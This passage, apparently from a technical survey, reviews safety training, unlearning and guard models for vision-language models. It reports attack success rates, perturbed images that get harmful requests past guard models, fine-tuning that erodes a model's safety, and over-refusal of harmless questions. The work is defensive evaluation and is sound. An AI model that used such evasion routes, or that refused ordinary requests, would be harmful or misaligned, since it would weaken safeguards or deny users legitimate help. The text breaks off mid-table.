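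With Ding and colleagues' method, average accuracy on five general tests rose slightly, from 60.47% to 61.30%, but correct responses to safe scenes fell by 12 points. That drop is a trade-off, although they say the method preserves general capabilities "without any trade-offs". General tests rarely include requests that might call for a warning, so they are a poor way to detect excess caution.

Results on the MIS test set look far better. Attack success fell from 80.12% to 0.24% on the easier items, whose images contain something visibly dangerous, and from 84.51% to 0.20% on the harder ones, where each image is harmless alone. Nearly all of the safe answers explained the danger instead of just refusing. Unlike the training requests, the test requests don't state their harmful intent in words, so the model wasn't just reacting to harmful words. The improvement also extended to privacy and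 self-harm when the researchers left those categories out of training. However, every MIS test item is unsafe, so a model that had learned to warn about any pair of images would get the same score.

SIUO, the set of harmless images and harmless requests that are dangerous together, provides better evidence because each item has only one image. The share of safe responses rose from 24.85% to 64.23% after training on VLGuard's rewritten answers and to 71.26% after training on the two-image data, so most of the gain came from the written reasons. SIUO has no safe combinations either, so the higher scores could reflect better reasoning or more frequent warnings.

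Supervised training copies another model's explanations. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own and strengthens the ones that score well. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several responses to the same input, and an automatic scorer gives response $i$ a reward $r_i$. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

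A positive $A_i$ makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For visual safety, the scorer can give one point each if the model correctly judges the image, the text and their combination, and a fourth if it then answers appropriately. If four responses earned 4, 3, 1 and 0 points, their values of $A_i$ would be about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

This method directly rewards correct judgement of the combination, which is where the models on SSU-Bench tended to fail. But if all the responses miss the same hazard and earn the same reward, the model has no difference to learn from. Mistakes in the safety labels also make the reward wrong. And a model can earn reward for a correct written verdict that has little influence on its answer, unless the scorer also checks that the verdict and the answer agree.

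### Unlearning without a refusal label

Machine unlearning drops the target refusal from safety training. Chen and colleagues proposed it after finding that training on VLGuard had tied refusals to a prompt's opening words, such as "share". They kept the general objective $\ell_u + \gamma \ell_r$ but replaced $\ell_u$, the term that rewards refusal.

The first method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses

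$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\, \bigl\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v \bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $x$ is an unsafe example from the set $D_u$, made up of an image, a harmful question and a harmful answer. $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations in a few early layers (4, 5 and 6 in these experiments), $v$ is a random vector, and $c$ sets its scale. The loss is the squared distance between the activations and the scaled random vector. As training lowers this loss, unsafe examples produce activations with no useful content, so the later layers have little to build a harmful answer from.

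The second method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), works on the model's output probabilities:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right].$$

This loss is like direct preference optimisation with only a rejected example and no chosen one. As in that method, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the original. Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the pressure to move away from the old output fades. With $\beta = 0.6$, the value used here, the loss is 2.31 when the two probabilities are equal. It falls to 0.75 when the new probability is a tenth of the original and to 0.20 when it is a hundredth. The loss therefore pushes the model strongly away from its old output at first, then much less as the probability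 of that output falls.

Both methods would damage the model's other abilities if training did not also work to preserve them. For RMU, Chen and colleagues penalised changes to the model's activations on harmless examples. With this penalty alone, training was often unstable and sometimes ruined the model. They fixed this by adding LLaVA's ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless data.

The table gives attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. "Reworded" means the harmful questions open with "what" and the attacker has three tries. The last column gives average accuracy on four ordinary tests of answering questions about images.

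| | VLGuard | VLGuard, reworded | SPA-VL | SPA-VL, reworded | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 64.25% | 90.27% | 46.42% | 52.08% | 64.1% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 0.23% | 54.98% | 14.34% | 37.73% | 64.3% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 18.49% | 24.15% | 63.3% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 17.73% | 22.64% | 62.9% |

Unlearning greatly reduces the effect of rewording. On VLGuard, rewording the questions raises attack success against RMU, an unlearning method, from 1.29% to 10.18%, a much smaller rise than the mixed model's. On MM-SafetyBench, it raises attack success against RMU from 2.98% to 17.26%, compared with 48.81% for the mixed model. RMU lowers ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. Training on a random tenth of the unsafe examples recovers that point, but attack success on the reworded VLGuard questions then rises to 22.12%.

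On SPA-VL's original wording, however, RMU is less safe than mixed fine-tuning, with an attack success rate of 17.73% compared with 14.34%. SPA-VL is a fairer test of general safety than VLGuard because it supplied none of the training data. But mixed fine-tuning also refuses 68.68% of SPA-VL's harmless questions, compared with 18.11% for RMU and 14.72% for the original model. RMU may still be the better choice because it refuses less and withstands rewording, even though it doesn't block more plainly worded requests.

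A bigger problem is that RMU reaches its low attack success rate mostly by producing irrelevant text rather than refusing. On VLGuard's unsafe questions, 93.96% of its responses were irrelevant and only 4.75% were refusals. The judge model's instructions define "irrelevant" as vague, poorly written or nonsensical, which is what one would expect from a model with scrambled activations. NPO refused about half of the questions and gave irrelevant answers to most of the rest.

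Irrelevant text is safer than instructions for a crime, but it's a bad response to someone who asks about self-harm, and it doesn't tell an innocent user what went wrong. It also makes the over-refusal results hard to interpret. RMU refuses only 7.56% of harmless VLGuard questions when they open with "share", but if it treats a harmless question as unsafe, it will probably produce irrelevant text, which a count of refusals misses. The accuracy tests would reveal widespread damage to answers to normal questions, but the questions in those tests don't open with "share". Chen and colleagues would need to check whether RMU answers the reworded harmless questions correctly.

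They describe unlearning as "label-free" and think this is why it avoids spurious cues. The training examples no longer contain a written refusal, but someone still has to sort them into unsafe and harmless sets. "Share" appears only in VLGuard's harmful questions, so it still predicts which set an example belongs to. In principle, RMU could learn to scramble any question that opens with "share". Including the harmful answer in $x$ makes this less likely, because the answer is a much more direct sign of harm than the opening word. The attack results suggest that the cue became weaker, but they can't show that it disappeared.

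Removing harmful examples from the original vision training data is no substitute for teaching a model to refuse. When Chen and colleagues filtered unsafe items out of both stages of LLaVA's training data, attack success on VLGuard barely changed, at 65.66%.

### Moving harmful requests back across the boundary

MMAligner addresses a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues had found that harmful requests with images often fall short of the refusal boundary, and their repair trains the model to put them on the other side. If $s(x)$ is again a request's position along the safety direction and $\tau$ the boundary for requests with images, the distance past the boundary is

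$$\delta(x) = s(x) - \tau ,$$

which is negative for a harmful request that the model would answer. Two losses act on the harmful training requests:

$$L_{\text{lower}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{-\delta(x)})\bigr], \qquad L_{\text{upper}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0, \delta(x))^2\bigr].$$

The lower-bound term is large when a request is far short of the boundary. The upper-bound term is zero until the request crosses the boundary, then grows with the square of the distance past it. It is meant to stop training from pushing activations so far that the model can no longer write a sensible refusal.

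Zhang and colleagues call the lower bound "hard" and say that its penalty vanishes once a request crosses. The formula doesn't quite do that. At the boundary the penalty is still $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and it keeps pushing inwards while the upper bound starts to push back. They give the two losses weights of 0.5 and 0.05. With those weights, the pushes balance where

$$\frac{0.5}{1 + e^{\delta}} = 0.1\,\delta ,$$

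which gives $\delta \approx 1.2$. Considered on their own, then, the two losses move each harmful request to a point slightly inside the boundary.

Two more losses keep the activations of harmless requests close to their original values. The first is the average of $\lVert \tilde e(x) - e(x) \rVert^2$, where $e(x)$ is a harmless request's original activation and $\tilde e(x)$ is the new one. The second penalises changes in the mean and variance of a whole batch of harmless activations. It adds a further penalty when many activations drift the same way, even if each moves only a little, because a small shared drift towards the boundary would make the model more likely to refuse any request. Training alternates between the harmful and harmless losses, using 200 pairs of requests from MM-SafetyBench and activations from a single layer.

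Removing the lower bound shows how much it contributes to the effect. The table gives refusal rates on 772 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests held out of training.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 25.39% | 29.15% | 36.53% | 61.25% |
| Full method | 100.00% | 99.22% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Without the lower bound | 19.68% | 25.78% | 35.23% | 81.47% |

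Without the lower bound, three models are no safer than before. Llama 3.2 Vision still improves by 20 points, which is odd, since none of the remaining losses trains it to refuse more. Without the upper bound, the models refuse about as often as with the full method, but the average score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, falls from 70.7 to 68.4.

The first row of the table conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' earlier comparison, in which LLaVA-1.5 refused only six of 972 harmful requests with images. The 772 test requests come from those 972, so the model should have refused less than 1% of them, not 25.39%. The judge or the model's settings must have differed between the two measurements. The improvement is very large from either starting point, but its exact size is uncertain.

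They also varied the weights of the two bounds. The balance point depends only on the ratio between the weights, so halving the lower bound's weight should have the same effect as doubling the upper bound's. The results, averaged over the four models, fit this prediction well.

| Change to the weights | Calculated balance point | Refusal rate | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 99.81% | 70.70 |
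| Lower bound halved | 0.8 | 87.45% | 71.18 |
| Upper bound doubled | 0.8 | 88.23% | 71.36 |
| Lower bound doubled | 1.6 | 99.95% | 65.42 |
| Upper bound halved | 1.6 | 99.92% | 63.78 |

The good result depends on careful tuning of one number, how far past the boundary the developer pushes. A small change in one direction lowers refusal by about 12 points, and a small change in the other lowers the MMBench score by 5 to 7 points. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the ablation, because halving the upper bound lowered the MMBench score more than removing it completely did. This suggests that the scores vary from one training run to another.

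The chosen weights seem to do little harm to how models handle harmless requests. Scores fall by about 1.1 points on MMBench and about 1.6 on MMStar, a similar test. After calibration, no model refused more than 3.33% of a set of harmless requests. These rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, so they probably reflect one or two refusals among 60 requests, a sample too small to rule out moderate over-refusal.

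The judge counts bare descriptions of the image as refusals, which affects this result much as the definition of refusal affected RMU's. In two published examples of harmful requests, the calibrated LLaVA-NeXT only describes the picture, without declining. It does the same when a harmless request asks for strategies for economic growth. Some of its 99.22% therefore reflects failure to carry out the task, which is safe but doesn't show that the model recognised harm.

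Zhang and colleagues present calibration as reactivating a safety mechanism the model already has. But to move harmful requests and leave harmless ones in place, the model has to learn from the training examples how to tell them apart. It might learn this from the content or from something peculiar to MM-SafetyBench. The calibrated models did better on SaLAD, a separate set of everyday safety scenarios, where the average refusal rate rose from 23.75% to 75.00%, so some of what they learned must carry over to other data. Every individual rate in that test is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a sample of only 20 requests.

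### Bringing image vectors closer to word vectors

The repairs so far act on a finished model. ReGap, the method with which Yang and colleagues pull image vectors towards word vectors, acts earlier, at the projector stage. It adds a penalty to the usual captioning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert f^v_a - f^t_b \rVert_2^2 .$$

The $f^v_a$ are the $m$ image vectors for a training example, the $f^t_b$ are its $n$ word vectors, and the sum runs over every image-word pair. The number $\alpha$ scales the penalty to about the size of the captioning loss, so that neither dominates.

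Yang and colleagues describe this as fine-grained matching between image and text, but the formula doesn't match particular patches with particular words. Expanding the squares shows that the penalty equals

$$\lVert \bar f^v - \bar f^t \rVert_2^2 + \text{Var}(f^v) + \text{Var}(f^t),$$

where the bars denote averages and Var is the average squared distance from the average. The word vectors are fixed at this stage, so the penalty moves the average image vector towards the average word vector and reduces the spread of the image vectors. Taken alone, it would be smallest if every patch had the same vector, which would erase the picture. The captioning loss prevents this by rewarding vectors that still carry useful information.

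ReGap reduced LLaVA-1.5's average unsafe rate over seven tests from 50.4% to 44.8%. LLaVA-1.5's text-only backbone averages 12.4%, so most of the gap between the two remains. The benefit varies a lot between tests. The rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0% on harmful requests paired with related photographs, but hardly changed on FigStep, which presents harmful requests as text inside images (59.0% to 58.8%). Average rates fell more for two other models, from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4, which was evaluated on a smaller set of tests.

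The method adds only about 5% to the training time. Average performance on ten general tests fell from 49.6 to 48.5, a loss similar to that of RMU or MMAligner for a much smaller gain in safety. When the researchers applied the penalty during the later fine-tuning stage instead, some models stopped producing useful output. It's unclear whether an early correction would survive the much longer whole-model training of newer VLMs such as Qwen3-VL.

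### Hardening the image encoder

Adversarial training prepares the vision encoder for images whose pixels an attacker has altered. It searches for damaging changes during training and teaches the encoder to ignore them. A common form of the objective is

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2 \right],$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder in training, $\phi_0$ is the original, $x$ is an image, and $\delta$ (here a change to the pixels) may alter no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The inner step looks for the change that moves the encoder's output furthest. The outer step adjusts the encoder so that even this change has little effect. Nothing in the objective mentions harm, so the encoder learns stability rather than safety.

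Yang and colleagues tested two encoders trained along these lines, SimCLIP and RobustCLIP, in LLaVA-1.5. They combined each with ReGap as well.

| Unsafe rate | Altered images | Related photographs | FigStep lettering | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 59.1% | 68.3% | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| SimCLIP | 44.2% | 56.8% | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| RobustCLIP | 44.9% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 43.9% |
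| SimCLIP and ReGap | 29.1% | 38.5% | 44.0% | 33.5% |
| RobustCLIP and ReGap | 32.9% | 38.0% | 44.6% | 33.6% |

Both encoders help most against altered images, but they help almost as much with ordinary photographs, which contain no hidden changes to resist. This may be because the new encoders give the model less precise information about the picture, including its harmful content. The altered images were also a weak attack, since in the original results they produced fewer unsafe answers than the ordinary photographs did. An adaptive attack, with images computed against the hardened encoder, would be a much better test.

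FigStep shows why encoder training can't be a complete solution. Its images contain clearly written instructions, which a good encoder should pass on to the backbone. The backbone then has to recognise that the instructions are harmful.

ReGap reduces the average unsafe rate by about 6 percentage points alone and by more than 10 when added to either encoder. This suggests that ReGap and the encoders address partly different problems, but even with the best combination, the model is still unsafe in a third of cases.

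### Merging a safe model with a capable one

Training for vision and training for safety can also interfere with each other. Lee and colleagues tried two ways of combining them in a VLM built from LLaMA-2 Chat. When they mixed VLGuard into the vision training, attacks succeeded on 3.1% of requests with images but still on 44.8% of text-only requests. When they applied VLGuard after the vision training, attacks succeeded on 0.7% of each. However, that model refused 73.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 19.6% before safety fine-tuning, and its average score on three general image tests fell from 64.3 to 42.3.

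Nearly all of that fall comes from one test, MME, where the model's score dropped from 61.2 to 2.01. Its scores on the other two fell by only 3 to 5 points. Safety fine-tuning seems more likely to have disrupted how the model answers MME's questions than to have damaged its understanding of images, since that would have lowered all three scores sharply.

Their remedy is to average the weights of two models. One is the safe model, with weights $\theta_{\text{safe}}$. The other, $\theta_{\text{chat}}$, is the same VLM after further training on conversations about images:

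$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the safe model, and the best value was 0.4. Both models started from the same VLM, with weights $\theta_0$, so the formula also equals

$$\theta_0 + 0.4\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_0) + 0.6\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_0) .$$

In other words, merging applies 40% of the change made by safety fine-tuning and 60% of the change made by the conversation data.

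The merged model's average attack success rate was 0.52%, slightly below the safe model's 0.67%, and its score on the image tests recovered to 61.7. Only 40% of the safety change was needed, so the full change may have been larger than necessary. If so, less safety fine-tuning might work as well without a second model. Adding 40% of the safety change to the original VLM, with no conversation data, would test this.

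Merging takes little compute because it needs no further training once the two models exist. But Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the same tests they reported results on, so their figures probably overstate performance a little. They based the choice on a score that combined accuracy with attack success but left out over-refusal, the safe model's most serious fault. A merged model could therefore have an excellent score and still refuse many harmless questions.

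### How long the gains last

Developers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training to adapt it to a new task. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their repair still works after such fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the protected models for five passes over 1,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data, then measured refusals on MM-SafetyBench again.

| Average refusal rate, four models | Before further training | After further training |
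|---|---|---|
| MMAligner | 99.81% | 83.00% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 200 harmful examples | 67.26% | 44.25% |
| Training to refuse both harmful and harmless requests | 100.00% | 40.25% |

MMAligner lost the smallest share of its refusals, about a sixth, while ordinary safety fine-tuning lost about a third. With the recipe in the last row, the refusal rate fell almost to 38%, the rate for models with no protection. This makes sense because ordinary examples directly contradict a tendency to refuse everything.

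Zhang and colleagues think that MMAligner's effect lasts because later training is unlikely to disturb the safety direction. This is plausible but untested, since they didn't measure where the harmful requests lay after the extra training. The models' refusal rate still fell by 17 points after training on a small amount of harmless data, so a developer who adapts a protected model can't assume that the original test results still apply.

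Fine-tuning on harmful data can do much more damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that already had safety training, on 1,500 examples from a set of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, using 250 everyday pictures with questions in one test and 150 text prompts in another.

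The researchers measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 100. The fine-tuned model answered each question three times, a judge model scored the answers, and the researchers averaged the worst score for each question. Because the questions were ordinary, the result reflects how harmful the model had become without any harmful request, unlike an attack success rate. Keeping the worst of three answers makes the score higher than a typical answer's would be.

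The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The rank sets the size of these matrices, which limits how much the model can change. The original model scored 1.37 on the picture test.

| Training data | LoRA rank | Score with pictures | Score with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| All harmful | 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |

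At rank 8, a text-only test would have missed the problem completely, which supports Gulati and Raval's conclusion that such tests can seriously underestimate the damage to a VLM. But their training examples all included pictures, so the picture test also resembled the training more closely than the text-only test did. Training on harmful text alone might well produce the opposite gap.

They also mixed harmful examples with harmless ones and reported a score of 39.12 when only 10% of the data was harmful. The score and its margin of error (1.51) are identical to those for rank 8 with all-harmful data. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree this precisely, so one of the figures may be a copying mistake. The claim that a small share of harmful data causes serious damage needs a corrected number.

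Gulati and Raval tried to reverse the damage by fine-tuning the model again on harmless answers and, separately, by pushing its activations away from the harmful behaviour while it ran. Both methods greatly reduced the misalignment score, and fine-tuning worked better, but neither fully restored the model's original behaviour.

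## What does a separate guard model do, and how well does it judge?

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on new data can undo its safety training, but it leaves a guard model untouched, because the guard is a separate network with its own weights. The guard takes the user's input and a written policy and returns a verdict. For an image $I$, a text $T$ and a policy $P$, it computes

$$G(I, T, P) = (y, c),$$

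where $y$ is "safe" or "unsafe" and $c$ is the category of the policy that the content violates, if any. The policy describes each category in words and forms part of the guard's prompt, so an operator can change it without retraining the guard. Most recent guards are themselves small VLMs that developers have fine-tuned for this one task, which means they can share the weaknesses of the models they check.

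### One request, two checks

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model built at Meta that can check a request before it reaches the VLM and check the answer afterwards. To show why requests are hard to judge, the paper gives the example of a user who uploads a photograph of several objects, including an illegal weapon and a lamp, and asks "how do I buy this".

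The input check has only the photograph and the question, and the right verdict depends on which object the user means. If the request passes and the VLM explains where to buy the lamp, the output check also has that answer, which removes the ambiguity. If the VLM's own safety training leads it to refuse a harmful request, the output check doesn't need to block the refusal.

The output check has all the information that the input check has, but the input check can stop a request before the VLM processes it. The input check also judges the request itself, so it can flag a harmful aim even when the VLM would have refused to help.

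| Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's own test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 89.1% | 62.3% | 73.3% | 5.2% |
| Output check | 96.1% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 1.6% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

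The input check misses 38% of harmful requests, while the output check misses about 8% of harmful answers. GPT-4o, prompted with the same categories, caught 84.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 48.5% of the harmless ones. Some of those false alarms occurred because Chi and colleagues recorded an "unsafe" verdict whenever GPT-4o declined to classify a request.

The precision figures depend on how common harmful content is in the test. The input check's results imply that about 41% of the test requests were harmful. If only 1% of a real service's requests were harmful, then out of 10,000 requests the same guard would flag 62 harmful ones and about 515 harmless ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged requests would be harmless.

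The output check is also harder to fool. With full access to the guard's weights, Chi and colleagues made small changes to the images in 100 harmful conversations. The input check then passed 70% of the harmful requests, up from 21%. The output check passed 22% of the harmful answers, up from 6%, and only 27% when changes to the image were unlimited. The smaller rise makes sense, because changing the image doesn't change the words of the answer. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that attacks can also cause the opposite error, with altered harmless images making guards block legitimate requests.

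### Guards that go straight to a verdict

Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on 22,500 requests and 40,034 answers. People wrote requests to go with images, Llama models wrote the answers, and people or a much larger Llama model labelled them. The guard's policy has 13 categories, from violent crime to false information about elections. During training, the developers shuffled the category numbers and dropped categories that didn't apply to the example, so the guard had to use the policy in its prompt instead of memorising one list. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and also takes text and images.

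LlavaGuard judges images alone. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built it from 5,466 samples that people had labeled with safety ratings and categories. They wanted its verdicts to follow the policy, since cannabis, for example, is legal in some countries and not in others. So they took some unsafe images and changed the policy to permit the category in question, which made "safe" the correct verdict.

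On held-out images, the larger LlavaGuard reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images) of 90.84%. The published scores imply that it also judged about 89% of cases correctly where the policy had changed, compared with about 17% for ImageGuard, another image guard. ImageGuard seems to have learned one fixed policy and kept applying it.

A guard that never flags anything would get a perfect score on the policy test, however, because the correct answer is always "safe". Llama Guard 3 Vision came close to this, flagging only 0.56% of the unsafe images. That rate is weaker evidence against the guard than it seems, because Meta's policy covers answers that encourage or enable harm, and an image without a conversation hardly fits its categories.

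Google's ShieldGemma 2, which *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes, takes an image and one policy at a time and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the image violates it. Instead of using the bare answer, the developers turn the probabilities of the two words into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/\kappa} + \alpha}{e^{\ell_{\text{Yes}}/\kappa} + e^{\ell_{\text{No}}/\kappa} + 2\alpha}.$$

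Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of each word, $\kappa$ controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between the two log-probabilities, and $\alpha$ pulls the score towards one half. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the score is 0.7. An operator can set the blocking threshold at 0.5 or 0.9, depending on which mistakes are worse for the service.

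The training set has about 10,000 generated images for each of three policies (sexual content, dangerous content and gore) and 120,000 images from the web, with labels from Gemini. F1 was between 85.0% and 93.7% on Google's own test, whose images came from a similar generation pipeline. For sexual content, F1 was 88.6% on that test but 64.2% on an outside collection of real and generated images, relabelled to fit Google's policy. The developers say the guard isn't designed for conversations or for harm that arises only from combining an image with text.

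### Guards that write out their reasons

Judging a hazard that depends on both the picture and the request takes some reasoning, which a one-word verdict doesn't allow. GuardReasoner-VL therefore writes an analysis before it decides. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, extended the approach to video and audio, with 181,000 training samples. The researchers first trained the guard to imitate reasoning written by larger models, then used reinforcement learning on cases where its repeated attempts disagreed. The guard received half a point each for correct verdicts on the request and on the answer. It lost points for length only if both verdicts were correct, so it had no incentive to shorten its reasoning on cases it was getting wrong.

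To train OmniGuard, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 210,000 samples and gave the correct label for each to a larger model, which wrote an explanation of it. This produces explanations easily, but a model that already has the label can justify it even if the same reasoning would not have led to it. A guard trained on these explanations may learn to write good ones without relying on them to reach its verdicts.

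Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their guard model, *ProGuard*, only by reinforcement learning, without first having it imitate another model. They used 87,000 samples, split almost evenly between text, images and combinations of the two. They also removed categories from the policy at random, so that the guard had to recognise and name dangers missing from the list. Its reasoning averaged 52 tokens, compared with 114 for a version that first imitated GPT-4o, and neither version was clearly more accurate.

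Yu and colleagues ran several guards on the same tests. The figures are F1 scores.

| Guard | BeaverTails-V, requests with images | LlavaGuard test, images | BeaverTails-V, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 41.93% | 0.00% | 66.62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.53% | 55.04% | 62.80% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion parameters | 80.45% | 70.41% | 66.13% |
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 88.36% | 74.34% | 83.10% |
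| GPT-4o mini, with a prompt | 75.33% | 75.20% | 63.50% |

The reasoning guards do much better on requests and images, but the table doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. ProGuard was trained on other examples from both collections, and GPT-4o mini, which wasn't trained specifically as a guard, slightly beats it on images. The first column also may not test judgement well, because Yu and colleagues note that every request in BeaverTails-V is unsafe. Unless they added harmless requests to the test, a guard that flagged everything would score 100%.

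GuardReasoner-Omni's results have the same problem, because the model was trained partly on data from four of the five image collections used to test it. Its larger version averages 92.42% on image requests across the five collections, compared with 76.13% for GuardReasoner-VL and 38.76% for Llama Guard 4.

### Reasoning that stays inside the model

Guard models are slow when they write out their reasoning. The text-only GuardReasoner with 8 billion parameters takes 792 milliseconds per input, mostly to generate about 270 tokens of analysis that people read only if there is a complaint. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time to 57 milliseconds.

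The guard model RealGuard feeds its last internal activation back in as the next input, without converting it into a word. Its developers started from a guard that wrote out its reasoning, then replaced the written reasoning with these internal steps, first for judging the request, then for detecting a refusal, and finally for judging the answer. The guard stops when the probability of an end marker is high enough, or at a fixed limit. A separate small model can write an explanation afterwards on request.

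The average F1 over three text tasks rose slightly, from 83.95% to 84.91%. In a matched comparison, the same model trained to give labels directly reached 82.95%, about two points below RealGuard. The internal steps therefore seem to help, although the 8-billion-parameter version takes only 1.6 of them on average. Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason, scored 84.50% in 64 milliseconds, so the case for any kind of reasoning on text is fairly weak.

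The evidence on images is limited. The researchers applied the method to the 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL and report F1 gains of 1.00 to 1.25 points on three tests. None of the tests isolates harm that arises only from the combination of picture and request, where reasoning should matter most.

### Allow, warn, review or refuse

Nearly all of these guards give a final verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and an operator usually turns "unsafe" into a refusal. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which neither verdict helps much. A user asks where the elevator is, and the photograph shows flames and smoke. Directions to the elevator would be dangerous, but a refusal would leave someone in a burning building without help.

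Their guard, JudiAct, chooses one of four actions:

- **Allow** lets the VLM answer normally.
- **Warn** permits help, but with a warning or a restriction.
- **Review** asks for clarification or verification, because something that decides whether help is permissible is missing.
- **Refuse** blocks help that the rules prohibit.

The right response to the fire is a warning and evacuation advice. If the user asks whether to use an extinguisher whose label is unreadable in the photograph, the right action is review, because nobody can tell from the picture whether the extinguisher suits that kind of fire.

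JudiAct is Qwen3-VL-4B with a small set of additional trained weights. Its main training set has 20,126 audits, 10,281 of requests and 9,845 of proposed answers. The labels record the action and the grounds for it, such as visible danger, the user's intent, the relevant rule, and risk in the combination of image and request. Two people labelled each case independently, and others settled their disagreements. Across all the training and test data, the two labellers chose the same action 85.51% of the time.

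The guard writes three short notes on what the input establishes, what condition governs the help, and how the rules apply. It then reads the notes together with the original input, fills in the diagnostic labels and picks the action. Each decision takes a median of 4.47 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds when the backbone gives only a verdict. A second stage of training replaces one note at a time and rewards replacements that make the correct labels more likely.

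JudiBench, the accompanying test set, has 2,371 requests and 2,903 proposed answers. On this set, He and colleagues measure performance by Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each action. On requests, JudiAct's F1 is 82.86% for allow, 76.23% for warn, 61.25% for review and 80.76% for refuse, so its Macro-F1 is 75.28%. Macro-F1 gives review, with 348 requests, the same weight as allow, with 1,035, so this score doesn't mean that a quarter of JudiAct's decisions are wrong. A guard that always chose allow would be right 44% of the time but have a Macro-F1 of only about 15%.

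The untrained backbone scored 43.84%. Most of JudiAct's gain comes from having labelled examples, since the same backbone trained on the actions alone reached 73.77%. The notes, the diagnostic labels and the second stage together added 1.5 points.

### Crossing two pictures with two requests

He and colleagues paired each of two images with each of two requests to test whether a guard model's verdict depends on the combination. In one group, the images show different parts of a lifting sling, one of them frayed. One request is about lifting a load, and the other is about using the sling in a lesson with no load. The table shows which combinations create a risk.

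| | Lifting a load | Lesson with no load |
|---|---|---|
| Frayed part | Risk | No risk |
| Other part | No risk | No risk |

(Lifting with the second picture still calls for a warning to check the whole sling, but the picture itself shows no damage.) If $f_{ij}$ is 1 when image $i$ with request $j$ is risky and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Delta = (f_{00} - f_{01}) - (f_{10} - f_{11}),$$

which here is $(1 - 0) - (0 - 0) = 1$. A guard that scored the picture and the request separately and added the two scores would always get $\Delta = 0$. Groups in which $\Delta$ isn't zero therefore test something that neither input can settle alone.

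On this combined risk, JudiAct has a Macro-F1 of 52.74% over the whole of JudiBench, compared with 5.97% for its untrained backbone. The improvement is real, but its size is misleading because the backbone scored low mostly by answering "uncertain" rather than by judging hazards safe. The possible labels are "risk", "no risk" and "uncertain", and the backbone answered "uncertain" in 389 of the 480 cases in the crossed groups.

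JudiAct's score isn't high either. It judged the risk of all four combinations correctly in 39 of 120 groups, including 19 of the 60 where $\Delta$ wasn't zero. The backbone did so in one of the 120.

### What gets through to the user

A more accurate verdict helps only if it improves the final answer. He et al. put various guards in front of the same VLM, an ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B, and judged the resulting answers. An "unsafe" verdict triggered a fixed refusal, while JudiAct's "warn" verdict triggered a new prompt asking for a careful answer.

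| Guard used as input check | MM-SafetyBench, attack success | VLSBench, safe answers | XSTest, harmless questions answered | SIUO, safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.78% | 58.55% | 96.40% | 47.31% |
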